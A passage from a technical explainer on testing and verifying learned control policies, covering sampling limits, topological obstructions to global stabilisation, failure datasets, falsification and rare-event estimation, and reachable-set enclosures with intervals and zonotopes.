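| 8 | −0.17 | 65 times as many | −0.22 | 23 times as many |

Adversarial sampling adjusts the initial states so that runs end far from the endpoints already found, an idea that testers also use to search for failures. With 3,000 runs, it reduced the error by 39%, 36% and 31% for the three arms, but with a handful of runs it sometimes did worse than uniform sampling. The number of runs needed to halve the error still rises with each link added to the arm.

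Based on a curve that Liu and colleagues fit to the uniform slopes, twelve variables would require about 380 times as many runs. This estimate is little more than a guess, because the curve has three parameters and was fit to only three points.

In the measurements, halving the error multiplied the number of runs by less than the worst-case factor of 2^n, which is 16, 64 and 256 for the three arms. The lower bound means that some system in the class is this hard, but Liu and colleagues stress that a particular system may be much easier. The difficulty depends on how much the system's motion expands small volumes. A good controller tends to bring runs together, and in the robot-arm experiment the error grew only slowly with the horizon.

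The sampling distribution can cause gaps even in two dimensions. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues drew initial states from three distributions on a disk and stretched the disk by a factor of 2.7 in one direction. With a million uniform samples, one of their estimators had an average error of 0.007. The error was 0.06 when the density fell towards the edge of the disk as the square of the distance from the edge, and 0.18 when it fell as the fourth power.

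The lower bound applies only to independent runs. For runs chosen using earlier results, the only evidence about shape recovery is the experiment, although the zeroth-order bound on the miss distance covers them too. Recovering the reachable set's shape is also a different task from deciding whether every run reaches the goal. If all runs end deep inside the goal set, the tester doesn't need the exact outline of the reachable set. Runs may also enter the goal set at different times, so the reachable set at any single time can extend outside the goal set even though every run succeeds.

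### Failure sets with no volume

Without a deadline, the policy on the circle fails only from θ = π, which uniform sampling has zero probability of hitting, however many samples are drawn. Further training can shift this failing state but cannot remove it if the policy u stays continuous and keeps the point in the goal set by pushing inwards at both ends. Such a policy is negative at θ = 0.1 and positive at θ = −0.1, so it must be zero somewhere on the long way round between them, and a point that starts there never moves.

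Bhat and Bernstein (2000), in *A topological obstruction to continuous global stabilization of rotational motion*, prove that continuous feedback cannot make an equilibrium globally asymptotically stable in a large class of systems with rotational motion. An equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable if every run converges to it and runs that start near it stay near it. If such an equilibrium existed, the system's motion would continuously shrink the whole state space to a single point. A plane can shrink this way, but a circle cannot without breaking, and neither can the set of orientations of a rigid body.

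Loosely speaking, the theorem covers every mechanical system with at least one rotational degree of freedom, including pendulums and spacecraft. Giving the controller continuous internal memory does not help. *Hybrid control, Manifolds and Kupka* reaches the same conclusion for smooth systems on such spaces under any Lipschitz feedback law, including standard neural networks.

The initial states from which a controller fails to reach its goal usually have zero volume. *A geodesic feedback law to decouple the full and reduced attitude* (2017) proves this for one rotation controller, in any number of dimensions. No proof could cover every initial state, so formal methods also have to weaken the claim. For example, the method in *Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification on Manifolds with Applications in Spacecraft Attitude Control* (2026) proves convergence from all initial states except a set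 of measure zero.

A set with zero volume can still be large in extent. For a pendulum, whose state is an angle and a speed, the initial states from which it comes to rest at an unstable equilibrium form a curve in the plane of possible states. In systems with more variables, such states can form a surface that crosses the entire initial set.

A deadline gives such a set some thickness, because runs that start close to it spend a long time near the unstable equilibrium. On the circle, shortening the horizon from 20 to 5 widens the failure set from 8.2e-8 to 0.27 on each side of π, so 8.5% of all starts fail.

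The obstruction applies to reaching the goal and staying there. Bhat and Bernstein give the example dθ/dt = sin²(θ/2), in which a point moves around a circle in one direction and stops only at 0. Direct integration shows that every start enters the goal set |θ| ≤ 0.1 within 80 time units, so the claim that all starts reach the goal is true for that horizon. But a small push past 0 sends the point out of the goal set and all the way around the circle.

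A policy can also avoid the obstruction by being discontinuous. *On topological properties of closed attractors* (2025) notes that a single jump or switch in the feedback is enough for global stabilisation. On the circle, a policy can reach 0 from every start by turning at full speed in the shorter direction, with a fixed choice of direction at exactly π. However, this policy is vulnerable to measurement noise. Near π, a small error in the measured angle can reverse the command, and a series of such errors can keep the point near π.

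This happens with learned policies too. In *Hysteresis-Based RL* (2022), a policy trained on the circle with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, gets stuck near the point opposite the goal when measurements contain noise of magnitude 0.1. A standard remedy is hysteresis, in which the policy remembers which way it is turning and changes direction only when the measured angle is well past the switching point.

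A policy whose input is an angle that keeps counting after a full turn only appears to avoid the problem. The state space is then a line, so the policy can steer the angle to 0 from any value. But a body that starts at rest in the desired position with a recorded angle of 4π makes at least two full turns before coming to rest where it began. Bhat and Bernstein call this unwinding. They found it in some published spacecraft controllers, including some whose designers had claimed global stability.

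### Structure that turns runs into proof

A finite number of runs can prove a claim about every start if the tester knows how much runs from neighbouring starts can differ. The number of runs needed depends on how much the tester knows. One example is the circle with starts limited to |θ| ≤ 3, where the universal claim is true for the horizon of 20.

The velocity −sin θ has Lipschitz constant 1, so two runs that start s apart are at most s·exp(t) apart at time t. A run that is a distance m inside the edge of the goal set at time t therefore proves the claim for all starts within m·exp(−t) of its own. If the tester compares the runs at t = 20, each run covers only the starts within 2e-10 of its own, and an evenly spaced grid needs about 15 billion runs. Comparing them at t = 6.5 reduces this to about 35,000, because the bound on their spread is much smaller than at t = 20 and even the run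 from θ = 3 is already within 0.043 of 0.

The tester needs even fewer runs with a bound that holds only for the starts in question. The exact solution shows that, at t = 6.5, the distance between any two runs starting within |θ| ≤ 3 is at most about 0.3 times their initial distance. With this bound, 16 runs are enough to complete the proof. Liu and colleagues mention that the verification tool DryVR uses such bounds, called discrepancy functions, to generalize from a simulated run to nearby runs.

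The bound has to come from analysis of the system, because an estimate from the runs can make a false claim look proven. Suppose the tester spaces a million starts evenly around the whole circle, with π midway between two of them. At time 20, the runs from those two starts are at 0.0026 and −0.0026. Dividing the distance between them by the distance between the starts gives a slope of about 835, the largest for any neighbouring pair. Using 835 as the Lipschitz constant, the tester would conclude that every start on the circle ends within 0.006 of 0. That is false, because the start at π never moves. The true constant is exp(20), about 490 million.

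A valid Lipschitz constant is hard to get for a learned policy. Liu and colleagues point out that upper bounds on a neural network's Lipschitz constant can take a lot of computation or be far too high, and that estimates from samples are generally not guaranteed to be upper bounds.

*A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (Lew, Janson and colleagues, 2021) combines random starts with a known Lipschitz constant. The method takes the convex hull of the endpoints and enlarges it by a fixed distance in every direction. In one example, a small neural network controls a system with two state variables. If the constant is 1 and the hull is enlarged by 0.02, sampling 1,400 starts on the boundary of the initial set gives a probability of at least 99.99% that the enlarged hull contains the whole reachable set. Without a Lipschitz bound, no number of samples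 is enough for every problem, because a function that changes fast enough can have features that lie entirely between the samples.

The guarantee is probabilistic only because the initial states are chosen at random. Dietrich and colleagues observe that a tester who knows the Lipschitz constant can place them on a grid instead and get a deterministic guarantee with essentially the same amount of computation. They conclude that this is rarely worthwhile where a probabilistic bound is acceptable, because the computation grows exponentially with dimension. That judgement is fair when the tester has only a Lipschitz constant, but two stronger properties avoid the exponential growth.

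In a contracting system, the distance between any two runs shrinks at a known minimum rate. On the circle, this holds for |θ| ≤ 1, with a rate of at least cos 1, or 0.54. A point at 0 stays there, so at time t every other run from this arc is within exp(−0.54·t) of 0. This one run is enough to prove that every run starting in the arc reaches the goal by time 4.3.

The same argument works in twelve dimensions, where one run from the centre of the initial set can replace a grid of 10^12 points. But the tester has to prove that the system contracts at every state the runs can pass through, which requires bounds on the policy's derivatives throughout that region. The system with dynamics −sin θ also cannot contract on the whole circle, because it has two rest points and the distance between them never shrinks.

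Two runs of a deterministic system on a line cannot cross, because if they met they would continue together. So every run that starts between θ = −3 and θ = 3 stays between the runs from those two starts. Both have entered the goal set by time 5.7 and neither leaves it, so by then every run between them is in the goal set too. This proof needs only two runs, while the proof that used the Lipschitz constant alone needed 35,000.

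Starting the two runs within 1e-7 of π, one on each side, extends the proof to almost the whole circle. Both runs reach the goal at time 19.8, so the failure set lies inside an arc of length 2e-7 around π, or 3.2e-8 of the circle. This bound is certain apart from simulation error. It is close to the true value and about a hundred times lower than the 95% confidence bound from a million uniformly sampled successes.

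Here the tester only needs to know that the policy is Lipschitz with some constant, so that each initial state has exactly one run. If the policy updates its command only every τ time units, each step moves the point from θ to θ + τ·u(θ). Points then keep their order only if u never falls by more than 1/τ per unit of angle, so the tester needs to know this too.

In some higher-dimensional systems, if one initial state is at least as large as another in every coordinate, its run stays at least as large in every coordinate. The condition for this ordering is that each variable's rate of change never falls when another variable rises. The runs from the lowest and highest corners of a box of initial states then enclose all other runs from the box, however many dimensions it has.

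A policy that balances an inverted pendulum violates this condition. As the pendulum leans further, the policy must push it back more strongly than gravity pulls it down, so its angular acceleration falls as its angle rises. Most policies that hold a mechanical system at a target position work the same way, so two corner runs prove nothing about them in these coordinates.

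## How failures are found and gathered into datasets

A single failing run disproves the claim that a policy reaches its goal from every initial state, so testers can look for one even when the system has no known structure that lets a few runs prove the claim. Developers can also use a failure dataset, a stored collection of failing runs, to see what to fix. Its contents depend on how the collector chose the initial states, when each run stopped and which failures the collector kept.

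### Building the dataset

*FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) collected failures of a simulated robot arm. The arm's policy is a fine-tuned version of π0.5, a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and returns arm movements. The tasks, which include putting a book into a desk caddy and opening a drawer, fall into ten families with five levels of difficulty each, for a total of 50 configurations.

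The collector first freezes the policy, because every version of a network has its own set of failures. Li and colleagues used a single saved version throughout. The collector then draws the initial states and stores them with their random seeds. Li and colleagues reserved one block of seeds for training and another for evaluation before they ran anything, so they could not assign failures afterwards to whichever part suited them.

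Every run needs a cutoff. Li and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the robot had not finished within 1.5 times the mean length of the human demonstrations of the task. This rule gives the same label to a robot that has dropped the object and to one that is merely slow. In 20 of the failures they published, the robot finished the task later. On the circle, a cutoff of 5 instead of 20 would fill the dataset with slow successes. Storing the whole run, with a separate label for timeouts, lets others apply a different cutoff.

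The collector then removes runs in which the simulator was at fault. The 11,190 runs by Li and colleagues ended as follows.

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Objects did not stay still before the policy acted | 2,559 |
| Physics fault during the run | 105 |
| Success within 1.1T | 5,492 |
| Success between 1.1T and 1.5T | 1,017 |
| No success by 1.5T | 2,017 |

From the 2,017 failures, they also removed 166 near misses, in which the robot met every requirement except centring the object within 3 cm, and 46 failures with invalid starts, for example with objects overlapping by more than 2 mm. This left 1,805 candidates.

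A failure that begins with two objects inside each other provides no information about the policy. But rules that exclude such failures can also exclude real ones. If a policy rams the gripper into a table and the physics engine breaks down, the policy may be at fault. Li and colleagues left out physics faults when they collected failures, but counted them as failures when they later evaluated policies. Tests with an adversary also need rules for which failures are valid. *Dynasto* (2026) tests self-driving software against another vehicle that learns to provoke collisions, and discards collisions that the other vehicle caused by driving unrealistically close or in a physically implausible way.

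The next step is to replay each failure to check that it is reproducible. Li and colleagues saved the full simulator state and verified that the restored state was identical, but even this does not guarantee an identical run. When they ran the original policy from one stored failure, the run ended in a physics fault at step 371. When they repeated it with the same seed on the same model of graphics processor, it continued to the limit of 1,200 steps without a fault. Both runs count as failures, but a dataset should record how often a replay ends the same way.

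Sorting failures by cause is largely manual work. In one published dataset, a single annotator marked the interval in which each failure began and chose a label for it. About 31% of the failures were objects put in the wrong place, 30% were wrong objects and 15% were collisions. The rest were missed grasps, dropped objects, unclosed drawers and robots that got stuck. Because only one person labelled the failures, it is unknown how often a second annotator would have agreed. The *Dynasto* tool automates part of this work by linking failures with similar interactions, which reduces about 200 failures per tested system to about 12 patterns.

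Replaying a failure in simulation can also help identify its cause. *Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that use a learned model to predict the outcome of each movement. When the real outcome differs from the prediction, the robot rebuilds the scene in simulation and repeats the movement. If the simulated outcome matches the real one, the model's prediction was wrong. Otherwise, the simulator differs from reality, and more training in it may not help. For wrong predictions, Huang and colleagues generate many simulated scenes similar to the failed one, because a single example is too little to retrain a large network.

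Li and colleagues set a quota for each configuration of five failures for training and eight held out for evaluation. They went through the candidates mostly in seed order and usually stopped when the quota was full. Nobody looked at 534 of the 1,287 candidates sent for annotation. The published dataset has 629 failures, 245 for training and 384 held out.

### Why a failure dataset gives no failure rate

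Because of the quotas, the dataset does not show how often the policy fails. One task is to put a yellow book and a red mug on a shelf. At the easiest level, nine of 633 valid runs from the held-out seeds failed (1.4%). At the fourth level, where other objects replace the book and the mug, all 19 valid runs failed. Yet the dataset contains eight held-out failures from each level. The shares of the failure types also depend on the quotas, and Li and colleagues warn that these counts are not failure rates.

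The success rate across all runs before selection is also misleading. The policy finished within 1.1T in 64% of the valid runs (those without physics faults) made for the dataset, but in only 39% of valid runs in a separate evaluation with ten starts per configuration. The rates differ because the collection included up to 990 runs per seed block where failures were rare and as few as 30 where they were common, so easy configurations dominate the total. To get a meaningful failure rate, a tester has to calculate the rate for each configuration and weight it by how often that configuration occurs in use.

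### Searching for failures

Uniform sampling finds few failures of a good policy, but failures often cluster. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot policy that succeeded 86% of the time, with 95% of its failures in 25% of the initial states. If the initial states were sampled uniformly, the policy failed from about 53% of the states in that quarter and about 0.9% of the others. A tester who samples only from that quarter would find failures almost four times as often as one who samples uniformly from all the initial states.

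Falsification tools search for such regions automatically. They score each initial state by how close its run comes to failing, and an optimiser searches for the worst score. On the circle, arrival time is a good score. Its slope with respect to the starting angle is 1/sin θ(0), which is positive between 0 and π, so an optimiser starting anywhere in that range moves towards π. Golden-section search, a standard method for finding the maximum of a single-peaked function, finds a failing start in about 40 runs, whereas a million uniformly sampled runs would probably find none. But if the tool records only success or failure, the score is constant outside the failure set and the search is no better than guessing.

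Ravanbakhsh, Sankaranarayanan and Seshia (2019), in *Formal Policy Learning from Demonstrations for Reachability Properties*, searched for failures using the cost function of a slower controller that their policy was meant to replace. That controller plans by minimising the cost over the next few moments. They kept the learned policy fixed and used gradient steps from random starting points to look for initial states that maximise the same cost. This often found a failure within a few iterations, faster than random simulation. Each failing run then supplied a correction for the next version of the policy.

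Another approach is to choose a bad outcome and work backwards. A point on the circle that is at θ = 0.2 at time 20 must have started 4.1e-8 from π, so a single run backwards in time finds a failure. *NExG* (Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala, 2022) does something similar with a simulator that only runs forwards. It trains a network to estimate how far to move the start to shift the state at a given time by a desired amount. It then simulates a run, measures how far the end is from the unsafe region, moves the start accordingly and repeats. In the paper's comparison, it needed far fewer iterations than S-TaLiRo, a widely used falsification tool based on random optimisation.

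When there are disturbances such as wind, the tester must search over sequences of disturbances as well as initial states. Some sequence of extremely strong gusts will make almost any controller fail, so it is more useful to look for the most likely failure. Adaptive stress testing treats this search as a reinforcement learning problem. As *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains, an adversarial agent picks the disturbance at each time step and the simulator reports whether the system has failed. A common reward adds up the logarithms of the disturbances' probabilities and subtracts a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so for independent disturbances the failure with the highest reward is the most probable one. Lee and colleagues used this method to find likely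 mid-air collisions with a prototype collision avoidance system for aircraft. Less likely failures also count toward the overall probability of failure, and together they can contribute more than the most likely one.

A network can also learn to predict which initial states will lead to failure, but a good policy provides few failures to learn from. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After 300,000 training episodes, a typical policy fell about once in 110,000 runs. The researchers trained the predictor on data from earlier, weaker versions of the policy, which fell far more often. They then drew many initial states, simulated only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the humanoid fell. The median search took 33 runs instead of 110,000. For a simulated car, it took five instead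 of about 1,000. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot work if the final policy's failures look nothing like those of the weaker versions.

Other predictors raise an alarm during a run. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) describe one that does so when the robot's observations look unfamiliar and its planned actions are unusually uncertain. They set the thresholds using only successful runs, which can limit false alarms but gives no bound on the share of failures the alarm misses.

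### From a search to a failure probability

A search favours bad starts, so the share of its runs that fail is far higher than the failure probability. Importance sampling corrects for this. Let d(x) be the density of the sampling law at initial state x. The tester draws n starts from another density, q(x), which favours suspected failures, and calculates

estimate = (1/n) · Σ c_i · d(x_i)/q(x_i),

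where c_i is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it succeeds. On average, each term equals the integral of q · c · d/q. The q cancels, which leaves the integral of c · d, the failure probability. The cancellation works only if q is positive wherever the policy can fail.

Suppose the tester draws each start with probability one half from the whole circle, and otherwise from the arc within 1e-6 of π. About 4% of the runs fail, and each failure has a weight of about 6.4e-7. With 1,000 runs, the relative error (the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true value) is about 15%, but the tester must already know where to put the arc.

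A predictor can supply this knowledge. If f(x) is the probability of failure from x, the variance of one term is the integral of d² · f/q, minus a constant, which is smallest when q is proportional to d · √f. Uesato and colleagues sample from this q by drawing starts from d and keeping each one with probability √f, where f is the predicted value.

The weights protect against a wrong prediction only if q does not come too close to zero. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, mix a small uniform share into the proposal q to prevent this. They score a finite set of candidates, such as 10,000 patches of terrain for a four-legged robot. If the share is ε and all candidates are equally likely in the target distribution, no weight exceeds 1/ε.

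Multilevel splitting needs a score but no advance knowledge of where the failures are. It breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. On the circle, with arrival time as the score, it works like this:

1. Draw 1,000 starts uniformly and run each one. The slowest 100 take longer than about 4.8, so 4.8 becomes the first threshold.
2. Discard the other 900 starts and replace them with copies of the slowest 100. Shift each copy by a small random amount, and undo the shift if the new start takes less than 4.8.
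3. Run the new set, and again take the time that the slowest 100 exceed as the next threshold. It is about 7.1.
4. Continue until more than a tenth of the starts take longer than 20.

Each threshold after the first is ln 10, or about 2.3, later than the one before. The seventh is 18.7, and about 26% of the starts that take longer than that also take longer than 20. The estimate is therefore 0.1^7 · 0.26, or 2.6e-8.

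If the N starts at each level were independent, the squared relative error would be about the sum over levels of (1 − p_i)/(N · p_i), where p_i is the share that passes level i. With p_i at 0.1 for seven levels and 0.26 for one, the sum is 0.066, so the relative error is about 26%. That takes 8,000 runs, whereas plain sampling needs about 560 million for the same error. In practice the error from splitting is larger, because the shifted copies resemble the starts they came from. Testers can reduce the resemblance by shifting each copy several times, which takes more runs.

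### When the search misses a kind of failure

All these savings depend on the score or the predictor guiding the search towards failures. Suppose the initial state on the circle also includes a battery's charge, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 that stays constant during the run. Suppose also that a flaw in training makes the policy return zero whenever the charge lies in one window of width 1e-6, while for any other charge it works as before.

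Almost every start with a charge in the window fails, so the failure probability is now about 1.03e-6, or 39 times higher than before. The arrival times of all other starts are unchanged and give no sign of the window, so the splitting algorithm still moves towards π. The chance that any of its 8,000 starts has a charge in the window is less than 1%, so it will almost certainly return about 2.6e-8 again. Repeating the procedure gives similar values each time, and the tester may take this agreement as evidence of accuracy. A million plain runs would have a 64% chance of finding a failure.

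Importance sampling has the same weakness, although its estimate is correct on average. In the scheme above, about half of the 1,000 starts come from the whole circle, and the chance that any of them has a charge in the window is about 1 in 2,000. Such a failure has a weight of 2, so it raises the estimate to 0.002, about 2,000 times too high. A tester who runs only one test will almost always miss such a failure and get an estimate about 39 times too low, with a small estimated error.

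The same can happen with a predictor trained on weaker versions of the policy. If the last stage of training introduced a new flaw, the predictor's training data contains no examples of it, and the predictor may rate the affected starts as safe. A sensible precaution is to reserve some simulation runs for starts drawn directly from the sampling law. If those runs all succeed, the zero-failure bound applies even if the score missed some failures.

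### Retraining on failures

Developers usually collect failures to retrain the policy on them. Ankile and colleagues do this in rounds with a real robot arm. In each round, the policy first attempts the task without help from 50 new initial states. A human operator then supervises another 50 or 100 attempts and takes over when the policy goes wrong. Some of these attempts begin where the policy has just failed. For the rest, an algorithm repeatedly chooses the initial state farthest from all those already used, to cover areas not yet checked for failures.

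If the operator takes over only after the robot drops an object, the robot learns only how to pick the object up again. The operator therefore also demonstrates the whole task from the same initial state. For putting a marker into a holder, the success rate after the first round was 38% with these extra demonstrations and 14% without them. After the second round, the two rates were almost the same.

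At the end, success was higher than with uniformly sampled starts by 34 percentage points for the marker, 10 for placing a nut on a peg and 16 for fixing a cable in two clips. These comparisons also include a second improvement, a learned value function that chooses between actions. Success also rose in simulation, where Ankile and colleagues changed only the choice of starts. Every round's evaluation uses new initial states, so retrying old failures does not distort the reported success rates.

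A policy can also improve on a failure dataset while getting worse overall. For FailPoint-X, a human operator took over from points within the training failures and completed the task 2,400 times. Li and colleagues retrained the policy on most of these recoveries and restarted it in the middle of the 240 held-out failures from the three easier levels. It completed the task in 51.9% of attempts, compared with 22.5% for a policy given the same amount of extra training on ordinary demonstrations. From ordinary initial states, however, the success rate of the policy retrained on recoveries fell from 43.9% to 14.0%.

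Slowness accounts for part of this loss, because the operator's recoveries used smaller movements than the original demonstrations and many runs reached the 1,200-step limit. With ordinary demonstrations mixed into the training data, the success rate from ordinary starts was 27.5%, but recovery fell to 45.3%. He et al. try to avoid this trade-off by keeping the old policy and switching to the retrained one only where the predicted risk is high. They report 59% to 67% fewer failures in walking and manipulation tasks, and 8% to 25% fewer on benchmarks for models like π0.5.

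The unchanged policy is an important control when testing a retrained one. In the same test by Li and colleagues, the unchanged policy completed the task from 22.2% of restarts, even though these runs had all failed originally. The restarts used new random numbers and often allowed more time. A retrained policy that succeeds on a fifth of its old failures may therefore not have improved.

On the circle, retraining can fix every failure in the dataset without changing the failure probability. All the stored failures lie within 8.2e-8 of π, where the policy has an unstable rest point. If retraining moves this rest point to θ = 3.0 and the policy pushes away from it about as strongly as before, every stored start reaches the goal well before the deadline. But the policy now has a new failure set of about the same size around 3.0, and the dataset contains no starts from it.

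Holding out some of the failures doesn't help, because the held-out ones are also failures of the old policy and lie near π too. Results from Uesato and colleagues indicate how far failures can move during training. They ran the final humanoid policies from the initial states that had caused falls in training, beginning with the most recent, and the median search took about 10,000 runs to find a fall. Old failures are still worth keeping as a quick check that known problems have not returned, but measuring the new policy's failure probability requires a new sample from the sampling law.

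### A million failed attempts to find a failure

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues stop searching if a million or more trials find no failure, and declare that the policy likely satisfies the property. A million independent draws from the sampling law without a failure would bound the failure probability at 3.0e-6 with 95% confidence. But their search combines random starting points with gradient steps, and the states reached by gradient steps are not independent draws.

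Suppose the starts on the circle are limited to |θ| ≤ 3 and the bad battery window is widened to 1e-4, so that about one start in 10,000 fails. A search makes 1,000 random restarts with 1,000 gradient steps each. Outside the window, the charge doesn't affect arrival time, so its gradient is zero and the search never changes it. The million trials therefore test only 1,000 different charges, and there is about a 90% chance that all of them miss the window. A million independent draws would find about 100 failures.

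If the tester draws the restarts independently from the sampling law and none of 1,000 restarts fails, the failure probability is at most 0.3% at 95% confidence, however many gradient steps follow each restart. The same calculation bounds the probability that a random restart leads this search to a failure. That probability is large where the score slopes towards the failures from far away, as it does around π, so a few restarts will find them. The tester usually cannot tell in advance whether the score slopes this way towards all the policy's failures.

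The paper also proves that if its learning loop ends with an accepted policy, the policy satisfies the property. The proof requires a verifier that never accepts a wrong policy. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that no perfect verifier exists for nonlinear systems in general, because the problem is undecidable, and they use the search instead. The theorem therefore no longer applies, and "likely" has no stated probability.

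## How reachable sets are bounded to prove that every run arrives

A verifier that is allowed to give no answer in hard cases can be sound, meaning that it never accepts a wrong policy. Most sound tools for learned policies compute an enclosure, a simple shape such as a box that is guaranteed to contain every state the runs can be in at a given time. If the enclosure lies inside the goal set, every run has arrived by then.

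The computation follows the control loop:

1. Enclose the initial set in a box, which gives each state variable an interval.
2. Bound the commands that the network can issue from anywhere in the box.
3. Bound the motion until the next command, for every state in the box and every command within the bounds. This gives a new box.
4. If the new box lies inside the goal set, stop, because the claim is proved. Otherwise go back to step 2 with the new box.

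*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) proves by induction that this kind of loop is sound. The first box contains every initial state. If one box contains every reachable state and the bounds in steps 2 and 3 leave nothing out, the next box does too.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls methods of this kind propagation methods and contrasts them with combinatorial ones. A combinatorial tool can, for example, write the network and the dynamics as one system of constraints and pass it to a general-purpose solver. Such solvers typically scale poorly, according to Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on a widely used verifier. A tool can also work backwards from a target set to the states that lead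 into it. According to *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), forward analysis predominates because a backward pass through a neural network is particularly hard to compute.

### One step by hand

Replace the formula −sin θ on the circle with a real network, though a very small one:

u = −0.6·h₁ + 1.2·h₂, with h₁ = max(0, θ) and h₂ = max(0, θ − 1.6).

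The function max(0, x) is called ReLU, and h₁ and h₂ are the network's two neurons. Between θ = 0 and θ = 3 the output roughly follows −sin θ, falling from 0 to −0.96 at θ = 1.6 and rising to −0.12 at θ = 3. The network outputs a new rate u every 0.5 time units, and the point moves at that rate until the next output, so each step takes θ to θ + 0.5·u.

*Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule for passing intervals through a layer. The lowest possible sum uses the lower end of every input with a positive weight and the upper end of every input with a negative weight. The highest sum uses the opposite ends. ReLU never decreases, so it can be applied to each end separately. For starts between 2.0 and 2.4, the rule gives the following:

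| Quantity | Interval bound | True range |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2.0 to 2.4 | 2.0 to 2.4 |
| h₂ | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Command u | −0.96 to −0.24 | −0.72 to −0.48 |
| Next angle | 1.52 to 2.28 | 1.64 to 2.16 |

The bound on the command is three times as wide as the true range because interval arithmetic does not account for both neurons receiving the same θ. The bound's lower end, −0.96, combines h₁ = 2.4 with h₂ = 0.4, but the first value requires θ = 2.4 and the second requires θ = 2.0.

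The same loss occurs when the bound on the network's command is combined with the motion. For starts between 0.4 and 0.8, the second neuron is off and u = −0.6·θ, so the interval bound on the command, −0.48 to −0.24, is exact. The next angle is 0.7·θ, which lies between 0.28 and 0.56, but adding half the command interval to the interval for θ gives 0.16 to 0.68. The enclosure widens from 0.4 to 0.52, even though the true set shrinks to 0.28. Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, describe this as the usual result of chaining a network tool to a dynamics tool. Each tool's bounds are tight on their own, but the combined bounds become loose after a few control steps.

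The enclosure starts 0.4 wide and widens at every step, so it can never fit into the goal set, which is 0.2 wide. Yet every run from these initial states arrives within six steps, since 0.8·0.7⁶ is about 0.094.

In this example the point moves at a constant rate between commands. When the rate changes between commands, the tool must also bound the motion. It can try a rough box for the whole period and check that no run can leave it. For example, the original policy gives dθ/dt = −sin θ, and a box from 0.85 to 1.15 can be tried for starts between 1.0 and 1.1 and a period of 0.1. Inside the box, dθ/dt lies between −0.913 and −0.751, so in 0.1 time units a run can get no lower than 0.909 and no higher than 1.1. The box is therefore valid, and the same rates put the final angle between 0.909 and 1.025. The true range is 0.918 to 1.013. The rough box is also useful when there is an unsafe set,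 because it covers the times between commands.

### Keeping track of dependencies

We can avoid the loss by writing the starting angles between 0.4 and 0.8 as θ = 0.6 + 0.2·α, with α unknown between −1 and 1. The command is then −0.36 − 0.12·α, and the next angle is 0.42 + 0.14·α. This is the exact range, because the angle and the command share the same α and their α terms partly cancel. After six steps the angle is 0.071 + 0.024·α, which lies inside the goal set, so a single enclosure proves that every run from these angles arrives, which intervals could not do.

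With several state variables, the shape is a zonotope, which is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own unknown between −1 and 1. A box is a special case. Any linear map turns a zonotope into another zonotope without error. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) uses the same unknowns for the controller and the physical system, which preserves the dependencies between them from one step to the next.

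A neuron that may be either on or off needs an approximation. Linear bound propagation encloses it between two straight lines. Suppose θ lies between 1.4 and 2.0, so that the second neuron's input, z = θ − 1.6, lies between −0.2 and 0.4. Over this range, max(0, z) is at most (2/3)·(z + 0.2), the line joining the two ends of its graph, and at least s·z for any slope s from 0 to 1. Substituting the upper line into the formula for u gives

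u ≤ 0.2·θ − 1.12 ≤ −0.72.

If we substitute the lower line with s = 1/2, θ cancels and u ≥ −0.96. Both bounds are exact, while interval arithmetic gives a range of −1.2 to −0.36.

The best slope depends on what the tool is bounding. For the next angle, θ + 0.5·u, a slope of 1/2 gives a lower bound of 0.92, but a slope of 0 gives 0.98, which is exact. This is one reason to bound the whole update at once instead of the network alone. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, does this by treating the policy and the dynamics as one graph of elementary operations and propagating linear bounds through all of it.

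Straight lines fit curved functions badly over wide ranges, so a Taylor model uses a polynomial in the unknowns plus an interval that contains the error. For example, if θ = c + r·α, then sin θ equals sin c + r·α·cos c with an error of at most r²/2, and a higher-degree polynomial usually reduces the error. Polynomial zonotopes extend zonotopes by allowing products and powers of the unknowns.

Raising the degree of a polynomial approximation can make an enclosure wider. The Taylor series of 1/(1 + 25x²) around 0 converges only for |x| below 0.2, although the function is smooth on the whole real line. Xie and Alanwar used polynomials of degree 10 to enclose the function's range for x between −1 and 1. The Taylor enclosure was 30 million times wider than the true range, and raising the degree widened it further. A Chebyshev polynomial, which approximates the function over the whole interval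 instead of around its centre, gave an enclosure that was too wide by a factor of only 1.3.

The sigmoid, a smooth switch from 0 to 1 that many networks use, has the same problem. If the switch has sharpness parameter τ (smaller means sharper), a Taylor expansion centred on the switching point converges only within a distance of π·τ, which is about 0.31 when τ = 0.1. The enclosures therefore have to be narrowest where the controller switches from one action to another.

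### Why enclosures grow

Some of the enclosure's growth reflects runs actually moving apart. Near θ = π, the policy −sin θ multiplies the distance between neighbouring runs by about e per time unit, so an enclosure that grew more slowly would leave some of them out.

Some of the growth in a reachable-set bound comes from the method used to compute it. Suppose the motion turns a square by 45 degrees in each step. The smallest upright box around the turned square is √2 times as wide, and the next step starts from that box. After eight steps the true square is back where it began, but the box is 16 times as wide. This growth is called the wrapping effect. Zonotopes avoid it because a turned square is still a zonotope.

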